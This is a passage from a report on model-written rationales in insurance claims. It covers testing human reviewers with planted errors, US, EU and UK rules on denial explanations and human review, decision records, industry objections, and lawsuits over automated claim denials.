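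The physician trial with wrong citations used the same idea, with 16 questions for each participant. An insurer's test should be as realistic. The planted errors should match failures found in benchmarks, such as an unmet condition, an exception that belongs to a different exclusion, or a cause that the file doesn't establish. An error that no model would make, such as a denial with no reason, would inflate the catch rate. The rationales should be as fluent as the ones handlers normally see. The test also needs correct recommendations, because a handler who overrules everything would catch every planted error.

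The more errors the insurer plants, the more precisely it can estimate how often handlers catch them. If handlers catch 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The insurer can learn almost nothing about a single handler from five planted errors, so the results are much better suited to judging a screen than an employee.

Plants can also settle which rationale works best. The insurer randomly assigns each planted claim to one of two screens and compares the catch rates, p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each screen needs about

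n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the current screen has a catch rate of 50% and the insurer hopes to raise it to 65%, n is about 167, or 334 planted errors in total. An insurer that reviews 20,000 claims a month and plants errors in 1% of them would have enough in under two months. It would need more if a few handlers reviewed most of the planted errors, because the same handler's results tend to be similar.

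Planting too many errors would distort the test, because handlers who expect an error in every second claim will read differently from those who expect one in fifty. The two fraud studies reached different conclusions after the researchers changed several features of the design, including cutting the share of fraud from 50% to 15%. Real errors also become harder to catch as models improve. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as errors become rare, because nearly all of their effort goes into confirming correct outputs.

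A few planted errors may counter this by giving handlers something to find. Telling handlers afterwards which ones they missed also seems sensible, but feedback alone may not be enough. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' trial learned after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not make them more accurate. An insurer whose handlers catch few of the planted errors should therefore change the screen or the time allowed for each claim, then plant errors again to see whether handlers catch a larger share.

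## What the law and insurance supervisors require

In many places, an insurer that denies a claim already has to give reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Supervisors also ask insurers to document their models, and some now ask for proof that human reviewers catch errors. An insurer could provide that proof by testing reviewers with planted errors. A model-written rationale can supply the reasons for a denial, but it does little to document the model or show that reviewers catch errors.

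### Reasons for a denial in the United States

American states regulate claims handling through unfair claims practices laws, many of which follow a model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The model act makes it an unfair practice to deny a claim without promptly giving the claimant a reasonable and accurate explanation. An insurer breaches the act if it does this in conscious disregard of the law, or often enough to suggest a general business practice. An AI model that leaves the same exception out of every denial could therefore put an insurer in breach within weeks, even though a single careless letter might not.

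California's claims regulations are more specific, requiring a written denial to list every basis the insurer knows of, with the facts and law behind each. If the insurer relies on an exclusion or condition, it has to cite the term and explain how it applies. In the earlier case of the infected wound, DeepSeek-R1 cited the pregnancy exclusion but not the seven-day limit on outpatient treatment. A handler who noticed the limit would have to add it to the letter. If nobody noticed it, the insurer could argue that it didn't know of that basis, but raising the limit later would make it look careless.

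A model-written rationale can serve as the explanation if it is supported, sound and complete, because these rules don't require an account of how the model weighed the facts. Faithfulness still matters to some extent, because California's statute refers to the basis the insurer relied on. A letter that cites an exclusion when a fraud score actually led to the denial is risky, even if the exclusion applies. However, the state's regulations let an insurer withhold information that would alert a claimant to a fraud investigation.

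Most private employers' health plans come under a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). Under the Department of Labor's claims regulation, a plan that denies a claim has to tell the member:

- the specific reasons and the plan terms behind them;
- what further information would complete the claim, and why the plan needs it;
- how to appeal, and by when;
- any internal rule or guideline that the plan relied on, or how to get a free copy;
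- for a denial on medical necessity, the clinical judgement as it applies to the member's own circumstances, or how to get a free explanation of it.

The sentence "The event fell within the waiting period" would cover only part of the first item. The four-part rationale for handlers in the previous section comes closer, because it includes what is missing from the file and what would change the decision.

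The regulation also lets members request copies of anything the plan considered or generated while deciding the claim, even if the plan did not rely on it. This probably includes a model's rationale and confidence score. A member could then learn that the reason in the denial letter differed from the model's rationale, or that the model's confidence score for its recommendation was 0.55. On appeal, a different person must decide the claim without deferring to the original denial. If that person ran the same model again and accepted its answer, the plan would have trouble showing that the appeal met this requirement.

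### Denials on medical necessity

Some states also limit who may decide that treatment was unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the software.

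Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, so neither a model's advice nor a colleague's is enough on its own.

Under both laws, a model can prepare a rationale for the clinician to read, but the rationale can't replace the clinician's decision. Even a perfect rationale wouldn't show whether the clinician had considered the patient's history, so evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as a log of the records the clinician opened and a note in their own words.

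The laws cover only part of a health insurer's work. In the medical claim from the start of this report, both states would probably require a clinician to decide whether the expenses were "reasonable and necessary". Neither law would stop the insurer from using a model to decide whether the event fell within the waiting period, which is a question about the contract. The same claim can involve both questions, so an insurer has to identify the ground for a denial before it decides who must review it.

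### What American supervisors ask about the system

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, the bulletin confirms that existing insurance laws apply to AI systems and sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of outside suppliers. About 24 states have adopted it. The bulletin covers how insurers control their AI systems, for which they answer to their state supervisor. It doesn't give customers a new right to an explanation.

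The NAIC's questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, is meant to help examiners check those controls. Twelve states took part in a pilot: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states used the questionnaire in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately, according to the NAIC minutes of August 2026. Each state could change or add questions.

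The pilot led NAIC to add questions about explanations and evidence to its *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. A staff summary of changes lists the question on explainability as new in version 5.0, along with a request for the name and page number of the document that supports each answer. NAIC also counts any model that advises on or automates a claims denial as having a "direct consumer impact", so an insurer can't keep a model that only makes recommendations out of the inquiry just because a handler makes the final decision.

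Version 7.0 adds guidance on human review. According to the Legal 500 article, examiners would consider whether reviewers have real authority to change a decision, whether they are competent to evaluate the tool, and whether the insurer can show, with measures such as override and escalation rates, that the review process works. Examiners would also ask for documents to back up what managers tell them.

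Many insurers may not have such documents ready. Imsirovic told the working group that the most consistent answer he hears to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversations and had not seen much documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

One such case proves that an override is possible, but not that reviewers catch most errors. An override rate doesn't prove it either. Here are two invented insurers:

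| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations that handlers correct | 50% | 100% |
| Right recommendations that handlers overturn | 2% | 1% |
| **Override rate** | **5.8%** | **6.0%** |
| **Final decisions that are wrong** | **5.8%** | **1.0%** |

Insurer A's override rate is (0.08 × 0.5) + (0.92 × 0.02) = 5.84%. The two rates are almost the same, but insurer A makes about six times as many wrong decisions. An examiner would learn much more from the catch rate on planted errors and the share of correct recommendations that handlers overturn.

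The working group planned to put version 7.0 to a vote at the NAIC's November 2026 meeting. The meeting ran from 14 to 17 November, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026), but the Legal 500 article, dated 18 November, still describes the vote as planned. Adoption is therefore unconfirmed. It would have limited practical effect because each state decides whether to use the questionnaire, and states can already ask the same questions under their examination powers.

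### When a score counts as the decision in the European Union

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on the customer. An insurer can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it or the customer has explicitly consented. If the insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The decision can use health data only if the customer has explicitly consented or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it.

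Refusing a claim determines whether a customer receives money under a contract, so Article 22 very probably covers it. Whether it also covers a referral for fraud investigation is less clear, and may depend on how long the customer has to wait and what happens in the meantime.

A 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an insurer to avoid Article 22 by having a handler approve every refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

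The court was concerned about a gap in protection. The bank made the formal decision but didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't made the decision. The applicant would then have had nobody to ask for an explanation.

The same gap can arise in insurance when a vendor supplies a fraud score and handlers refuse nearly every claim above a threshold. The judgment concerned credit, and the court set no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. High agreement alone does not show that handlers are following the score, since they will often agree with a score that is usually right. A better test is to compare claims just above and just below the threshold. Suppose handlers refuse 97% of claims scoring 0.60 to 0.62 but only 12% of those scoring 0.57 to 0.59. The two groups should have similar facts, so a jump that large suggests that handlers are following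 the score.

Before the judgment, Europe's data protection authorities issued guidelines on what counts as real human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These conditions are close to the ones in the NAIC's version 7.0. A handler who sees only a score and a one-sentence rationale is unlikely to meet either set.

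Germany's data protection act makes an exception for insurance contracts. It allows a fully automated decision that grants the customer's request, or one that applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, provided in the second case that the customer can ask for a person to review any refusal. This is similar to the routing design discussed earlier, in which a system may pay claims by itself but never refuse them.

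### What the customer can ask to know

Article 15 of the GDPR lets customers request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what that means in a 2025 judgment on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

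The court held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

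That is a counterfactual explanation. In the earlier fraud example, the insurer could rerun the model with the invoices in the file to confirm that it would not have referred the claim, and then tell the customer this.

The words "actually applied" set this duty apart from the American rules on denial letters. The customer is entitled to know how the system processed their data, so the explanation has to be faithful to that process. A rationale could be supported and sound and still fail this requirement. An insurer that lets a language model write the explanation without testing it against the model's behaviour has no good evidence that it complies. A list of feature attributions is closer to what the court described, but few customers would understand one without help.

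If a handler really makes the decision, the customer may have no right to this explanation. An insurer with weak human review can therefore owe more explanation than one whose handlers decide for themselves. Even without that right, customers can usually ask for the personal data the insurer holds about them, which is likely to include a fraud score or a written assessment of their claim.

EU law also requires insurers to give reasons for their response to some claims, whether or not they use a model. Under the motor insurance directive, an insurer has three months to make an injured person a reasoned offer or, if it disputes liability, to give a reasoned reply to the points in the claim. A model could draft the reply, but a standard paragraph that ignored the claimant's account of the accident would not meet the requirement.

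### Claims handling under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, sets out in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) how the list affects insurers. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include claims handling, so an ordinary claims model falls outside it, even in health insurance.

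A claims system can still come under another entry on the list. One entry covers emotion recognition, which the Act defines to include inferring a person's intentions from biometric data, so software that analyses a claimant's voice for signs of lying could be covered. Another covers systems that public bodies, which could include a public health insurer, use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A health insurer's claims model would also come under the insurance entry if the insurer used its output to set individual renewal prices.

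This limits Article 86 of the Act, which gives people significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A customer might have this right when a health insurer uses AI to price a policy, but usually not when it uses AI to refuse a claim. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR remains the main route to an explanation of a claims decision.

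The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on the listed systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, so an insurer with a listed system should check the date in the Act's current consolidated text. The delay does not affect most claims models, but other duties in the Act apply to them, including promoting AI literacy among staff and telling customers when they are dealing with an AI system.

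EIOPA's Opinion guides national supervisors on applying existing insurance law to insurance systems that are not on the high-risk list, including those for claims and fraud. According to the law firm William Fry, EIOPA expects insurers to keep clear records of AI-related decisions, tailor explanations to different readers and ensure proper human oversight. It expects more when a system could have a greater impact, which depends on factors such as how many customers it affects, whether any are vulnerable and how far it acts by itself. Expectations would be much higher for a model that recommends refusing medical claims than for one that sorts incoming post.

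In its Opinion, EIOPA accepts that stronger data governance or human oversight may compensate when an insurer can't fully explain how a system that processes text or images reached its output and no suitable alternative exists. Human oversight can do this if the reviewer can decide the claim from the file and the policy, but it works badly when the reviewer depends on the model's rationale to find errors, because a weak explanation then weakens the oversight too.

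### The United Kingdom

The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) claims rules require British insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject a claim unreasonably. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which came into force for most products in July 2023, also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the duty, firms must communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand and can use to make decisions, and must monitor the outcomes customers receive.

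The rules don't prescribe a form for a denial letter, so a model-written rationale is acceptable if it is accurate and the customer can act on it. "The event fell within the waiting period" would probably be inadequate if proof of an accident would have changed the result. If the customer complains, the insurer has to investigate and explain its assessment of the complaint, which requires more than repeating the original rationale.

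The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, so the main change has come through data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Under these, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an insurer must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

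The Act allows more automation than EU law does. An insurer can generally automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data if it tells the customer about them and lets the customer respond, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a car insurer can automate refusals of vehicle damage claims more freely than refusals of whiplash claims. To use health data in these decisions, the insurer needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest basis combined with a contract or legal authority.

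The most detailed British guidance on explanations, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, predates these changes. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published it in 2020. It separates the reasons for a decision from other kinds of explanation, such as who is responsible, what data the system used and how the organisation checks for fairness and safety. A claims rationale usually covers only the reasons and some of the data. A customer who suspects discrimination needs evidence from many claims, which an explanation of a single claim cannot provide.

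### How the demands differ

The rules fall into groups that test different properties of a rationale:

| Demand | Where it appears | What a model-written rationale contributes | What the insurer also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one decision | State claims laws, ERISA, EU motor directive | A usable draft, if it is supported, sound and complete | A check for missed exceptions and further grounds |
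| Account of an automated decision | GDPR Article 15 | An answer, but only if it is faithful | Reruns of the model on changed claims |
| Documentation of a system | NAIC bulletin and questionnaire, EIOPA's Opinion | One example of the output | Versions, test results, known limits and a named owner |
| Proof that human review works | NAIC version 7.0, SB 1120, HB 2175, GDPR Article 22 | Almost nothing | Logs of what reviewers read and changed, and catch rates |

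An insurer can meet one requirement and fail another. A clear denial letter that cites the right clause may satisfy a state claims law even if no physician reviewed the file, but in California a denial on medical necessity without that review is unlawful. Similarly, extensive model documentation does not help a customer who wants to know which document to send.

### The decision record

All four demands depend on records the insurer makes when it decides the claim. California's claims regulations already require files detailed enough to reconstruct what happened and when, and insurers must keep them for the current year and the previous four. For claims letters drafted by AI, the trade publication Coverager suggests keeping the claim information given to the system, the policy documents available to it, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter.

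For the medical claim, a fuller record might contain the following:

| What to store | Example | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The bill and hospital record as they stood that day | Someone adds or replaces a document |
| Policy wording | The version of clause 4.2 that applied to this customer | The insurer revises the clause |
| Model and settings | Version, instructions, search results and routing threshold | The vendor updates or withdraws the model |
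| Output | Recommendation, amount, confidence score and rationale, as displayed | A new run gives a different answer |
| Human review | The handler's first view, the pages they opened, any override and the reason for it | The handler forgets or leaves |
| Result | The payment or the letter to the customer | The system keeps only the latest letter |

The search results matter because a language model may have received only parts of the policy. If the search missed clause 4.2, a record showing the whole policy would wrongly suggest that the model had received the exception and failed to apply it. Settings matter too, because they can change a model's performance without changing its version number. Imsirovic cited a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they had ten times the computing budget, with no further training.

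A rationale generated later can't replace this record. Suppose a model refuses the medical claim in March because its search missed the accident exception, and the insurer stores only the refusal. The customer complains in September. By then, the vendor has updated the model and the customer has sent in an accident report. If a handler runs the claim again, the new model may find the exception and recommend payment. That would help the customer, but the insurer still wouldn't know what went wrong in March or whether the same error had affected other claims.

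If the handler instead asks why the insurer refused the claim, the result could be worse, because the model would be writing reasons for a decision already made. It might cite the exclusion in clause 7.3 but omit its exception. The letter would then give the customer a ground that played no part in the original refusal. Even the original model could give a different answer if it ran again on the changed file.

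A new review is still useful if the insurer labels it as new and dates it. American law restricts the use of late reasons. Before an employee health plan can uphold a denial on appeal for a new reason, it must give the member that reason and time to respond. In *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), a federal appeals court refused to consider a reason that the plan had not raised during its own claims process.

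The record can prove what the rationale was, but not that it was faithful. An auditor can test faithfulness later on the stored inputs if the vendor still offers the same model version. Many language models run on a vendor's servers, so insurers should do these tests while the version is in use. They also need to set a date for deleting the records, because the GDPR does not allow companies to keep personal data longer than necessary.

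### Insurers' objections and the regulators' answers

Insurers have objected that these demands are costly and vague. Insurance Europe, the European industry federation, argued in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) that insurers already have strict rules on risk management and that new obligations would hold back innovation without protecting customers any better. It also warned that supervisors would treat every "should" in the draft as a duty.

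The final Opinion states that it creates no new requirements, and it repeatedly ties expectations to the risk of each system. But EIOPA kept the word "should", so there is still concern about how supervisors will interpret it. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) supports the Opinion's approach but asks for reasonable expectations about reproducing results and long-term data storage.

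Storage costs depend on what the insurer keeps. If the text, scores and log for each claim take up 2 megabytes, 500,000 claims a year add one terabyte a year, which is cheap to store. Photographs and video need far more space, but the insurer usually keeps them in the claim file anyway. Staff time probably costs more than storage, because someone has to document each system, test it and answer the supervisor's questions.

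Explaining decisions is harder when an insurer buys its model from a vendor. Insurance Europe pointed out that the insurer often can't get the model's training data or code, and asked that reasonable steps to obtain information from the vendor should be enough. EIOPA replied that the insurer remains responsible for every system it uses. If a vendor's intellectual property rights prevent a full explanation, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, external audits or its own testing. Testing is practical for claims models because faithfulness tests don't require access to the code. However, the insurer needs a contract that permits testing and requires notice of updates, and Imsirovic told the NAIC that such terms can be hard to obtain.

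The industry's strongest example for protecting trade secrets is fraud detection. Insurance Europe argued that an insurer should be able to withhold details of a fraud model from some audiences, because people could use them to avoid detection. It accepted that auditors might still need an explanation of how safe and accurate the system is, and that a denied claimant might need one about fairness. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment is a similar compromise. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

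Secrecy is a weaker reason for an insurer to withhold information when a supervisor requests it. According to the February minutes (NAIC, 2026), states would rely on their examination powers to keep answers confidential, and version 5.0 of the questionnaire includes an instruction for regulators to cite the laws that protect the information. An insurer can therefore give an examiner the threshold and main inputs of its fraud model without publishing them.

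Insurance Europe also argued that language models often can't explain their choices in simple terms, and that a strict requirement would discourage insurers from using them. EIOPA largely accepted this when it allowed other safeguards to compensate. The federation also argued that nobody can measure the accuracy of generative AI as a percentage because its answers vary, which is much less convincing for insurance claims. A decision to pay or refuse a claim is right or wrong, and *InsClaimBench* reports accuracy as a percentage. When answers vary, an insurer can run each test claim several times.

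The federation wanted supervisors to accept oversight of the system as a whole, with people stepping in for important decisions or anomalies, instead of requiring a person's involvement in every case. That is reasonable for paying small, simple claims but poorly suited to refusals. The errors that matter most in refusals may not look like anomalies, since a denial that leaves out an exception looks much like a correct one.

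American trade groups have also won some changes. In *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, Hilton reported heavy criticism from them before the pilot began, and more than 20 comment letters followed version 6.0. Version 7.0 lets regulators leave out simpler models, such as fixed rules and formulas, and limits questions about data to high-risk models. It drops a separate question on agentic AI and another on testing for "proxy relationships", in which a seemingly neutral input stands in for a protected trait such as race.

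The loss of the proxy question matters for claims, because a single rationale doesn't reveal the kind of hidden bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions. An examiner can still ask about unfair discrimination, but an insurer that hasn't tested for proxies is now less likely to face a direct question about them.

The working group refused other requests. Regulators still choose whether to leave out simpler models, and the questionnaire still includes questions about staff using unapproved AI tools. The group also declined to limit "adverse consumer impact" to outcomes that break the rules. According to The Legal 500, the definition could therefore include lawful actions, such as non-renewals. By the same reasoning, it could include correct denials. The broad definition makes sense for examiners, who can't know which denials were lawful before reviewing them.

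Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's insurance department is surveying insurers about their AI systems to decide whether customers need more safeguards. Answers are due on 30 December 2026. A public workshop on 15 December will cover transparency, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology.

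## Why insurers say they need explanations, and what customers and courts ask for

Apart from legal requirements, insurers want explanations because they hope these will help staff accept an automated system, make decisions more consistent, reduce complaints and appeals, earn customers' trust, and be useful in a lawsuit or audit. Court papers from lawsuits over automated denials can help test some of these hopes, because they record what customers complained about and which complaints judges let proceed.

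### What insurers say they want

The largest recent survey is EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), which covers 347 insurers in 25 European countries. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) gives the main figures. Among the insurers, 65% use generative AI and another 23% plan to adopt it within three years. Most applications are still trials, and 64% are for internal work such as extracting data from documents. Only 84 of the 957 uses that insurers described involved agentic AI.

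Insurers in the survey described explanation as a difficulty with AI, not a reason for using it. EIOPA (2026) reported in its announcement of the results that insurers mainly wanted to work more efficiently and cut costs, and that more than half also hoped to improve customers' experience and their own decisions. They named hallucinations, or inaccurate outputs, as the top risk. According to DLA Piper, another main risk was the difficulty of explaining how a system reached an output.

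Of their reasons for needing explanations, insurers have done the most to act on audit. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, describe insurers logging prompts and outputs, which gives them an audit trail and lets staff compare a system's inputs with its outputs. Logging works even when nobody can inspect the model's internal workings, and it doesn't require a written rationale.

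The view that explanations help staff accept AI is based mostly on opinion. Swiss Re's *AI in Life & Health underwriting and claims* argues that successful adoption depends on how people interact with AI as well as on the technology. Benk and colleagues interviewed Swiss claims staff, who welcomed the idea of explanations.

Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* reports a February 2026 survey of more than 1,000 American adults by Insurity, which sells software to insurers. People had become more open to insurers using AI but remained wary of it making important coverage and claims decisions. Better explanations may not remove that wariness, because it is about who makes the decision.

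The usual business case for explainable AI includes greater consistency and fewer complaints, but there is little evidence for either. Neither EIOPA's announcement nor Swiss Re's account of its own claims system includes measurements of whether explanations improved consistency or reduced complaints.

### What two insurers show their handlers

Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims* describes ClaimsGenAI, a system used by its corporate insurance business. A single corporate loss can produce thousands of documents. The system sorts them, extracts useful data and compares them with keywords that staff have linked to past recoveries (payments the insurer gets back from whoever caused the loss). It also gives handlers the organised file and alerts them to possible fraud. Handlers can ask a chatbot about claims procedures. A specialist team examines possible recoveries,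 and people make the decisions.

Swiss Re says the system produced over 1,000 alerts for irregularities in its first year, along with hundreds of recovery opportunities that handlers had not found. The company handles more than 40,000 corporate claims a year, so the alerts would cover about 2.5% of them if each concerned a different claim. Swiss Re says a "significant share" led to savings, but it doesn't give the number of false alarms or say whether each alert came with a written reason. When a keyword triggers an alert, a link to the passage containing it would probably help the handler more than a written paragraph.

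Allianz has gone further towards automation. In 2025 its Australian business launched Project Nemo, a system for claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz says separate AI agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, and work out a payment. Another agent summarises the checks for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. Allianz reports that the system cut processing and settlement time by 80%. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* describes a similar system at Allianz Partners, the group's travel and assistance business, where AI agents cut processing from days to minutes and people still make the decisions.

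These figures measure speed and savings. An insurer could achieve both with a summary that handlers approve without reading, so the figures don't show whether the explanations help anyone find errors.

### One denial, written for two readers

A letter to a customer has to name the policy term and the facts behind the decision, and explain how to challenge it. Unlike the handler's rationale, it should leave out other people's data and any fraud indicators that would help someone avoid detection.

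In this invented example, a homeowner claims 6,200 for a kitchen floor damaged by water. The policy excludes leaks that last more than 14 days, with an exception for hidden leaks that the owner could not have known about. The handler's screen might contain this rationale:

> The recommendation is to refuse the claim under clause 5.3 (leak of more than 14 days). The plumber found rot that takes months to develop, and the customer said she had kept a bowl under the pipe since March (report, page 2). The neighbour downstairs reported a damp ceiling on 9 April (separate claim). The hidden-leak exception in clause 5.4 does not seem to apply, because the customer knew about the drip. However, part of the pipe runs behind a panel (report, page 3), which counts against refusal. Photographs behind the panel are missing, and a second, hidden leak could change the decision. The fraud score is 0.31,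 below the referral threshold.

The letter to the customer might read:

> We cannot pay your claim for the kitchen floor because clause 5.3 of your policy excludes damage from a leak that lasts more than 14 days. The plumber who visited on 2 June found rot that takes months to develop, and noted that you had kept a bowl under the pipe since March. Clause 5.4 does cover a hidden leak that you could not have known about, and part of your pipe runs behind a panel. If water also leaked there, you can send us photographs or a plumber's note and we will look at your claim again. If you disagree with our decision, you can reply to this letter by 30 September, and a handler who has not worked on your claim will review it free of charge. If you are still unhappy, you can complain to the ombudsman. We can also send you a copy of the plumber's report.

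Both versions include the panel, which shows the handler that the refusal could be wrong and shows the customer what evidence to send.

The letter leaves out the neighbour's statement, which is acceptable only because the plumber's report supports the refusal without it. If the insurer had no other evidence of a long leak, the customer could not answer the real case against her. The handler would need to find independent evidence or describe the statement without identifying the neighbour.

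The letter can omit the fraud score because the score didn't affect the decision. If a high score had prompted the refusal, omitting it would misrepresent how the decision was made.

### What explanations do for customers

No published experiment appears to have compared denial letters with and without model-based explanations among real insurance claimants. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged hypothetical decisions.

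In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about automated loan decisions. They varied whether the applicant received an explanation, whether a person oversaw the system and whether the applicant could contest the result. Explanations made people more likely to think the applicant had received adequate information. The ability to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either judgement.

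The last result is surprising, given how wary people in the Insurity survey were of AI making decisions. People may want a human to make the decision, but think only slightly better of an insurer if a human just oversees the system. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, and none of its participants had lost any money.

Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how fair automated decisions seemed to people, including decisions about car insurance prices. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. A customer normally gets one letter, so an insurer probably gains more from including the right facts than from choosing between styles such as a list of factors and a counterfactual.

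None of these experiments tested whether people could spot a wrong decision and get it reversed. Appeal records at least show how rarely people try. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, which is critical of insurers, gives figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the American public health insurance for older people. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about one denial in ten ended in a reversal:

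0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 0.10

Nobody knows how many of the other 2.8 million or so denials would also have been overturned on appeal. Some reversals probably happened because the patient or doctor sent in a missing document. A letter that named the document might have avoided the appeal, but these figures don't show how often a document was missing.

### What the lawsuits allege

Three American cases concern automated systems that assessed claims. None has reached a verdict, so the allegations against the insurers remain unproven. The UnitedHealth and Cigna cases involve tools older than today's language models, so they don't test rationales written by such models.

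| Allegation | What the complaint is about | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth let an algorithm replace the clinicians its policies promised | Absent human review | Going ahead as two contract claims |
| UnitedHealth wrongly ended care, in bad faith and against state insurance law | Wrong outcomes | Dismissed in 2025 because federal law overrides these claims |
| UnitedHealth's letters gave Medicare eligibility as the only reason for denial | Misleading reasons | No finding |
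| Cigna let an algorithm make decisions that its plans reserved for doctors | Absent human review | Going ahead; customers have asked to represent 3 million people |
| Cigna refused care that its plans covered | Wrong outcomes | Dismissed in 2025 because customers had not identified the plan terms |
| Cigna hid its use of the algorithm and gave untrue reasons | Missing or untrue reasons | No evidence of hiding before the court in 2025; no ruling on whether the reasons were true |
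| State Farm's screening delayed Black homeowners' claims more often | Unequal outcomes | One claim survived in 2023; later progress unconfirmed |

The complaints about human review have lasted longest in court. The judges dismissed the claims about wrong outcomes on legal grounds, without deciding whether each patient should have received the care, so the dismissals don't show that the denials were correct.

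### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. A lawsuit blames nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need.

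That prediction would be a poor reason for a denial, even if the insurer reported it faithfully. "Similar patients usually left after 19 days" might be exactly what produced the result, but it doesn't show that this patient was well enough to go home.

UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not the tool, make decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that owns the tool, describes it as support for planning care. But naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it, had an internal 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline,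 which would leave them little freedom to disagree with the prediction, whatever explanation came with it.

UnitedHealthcare (UHC) stated in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make claims decisions. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two contract claims against the insurer proceed because he could decide them by asking "whether UHC complied with its own written documents" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

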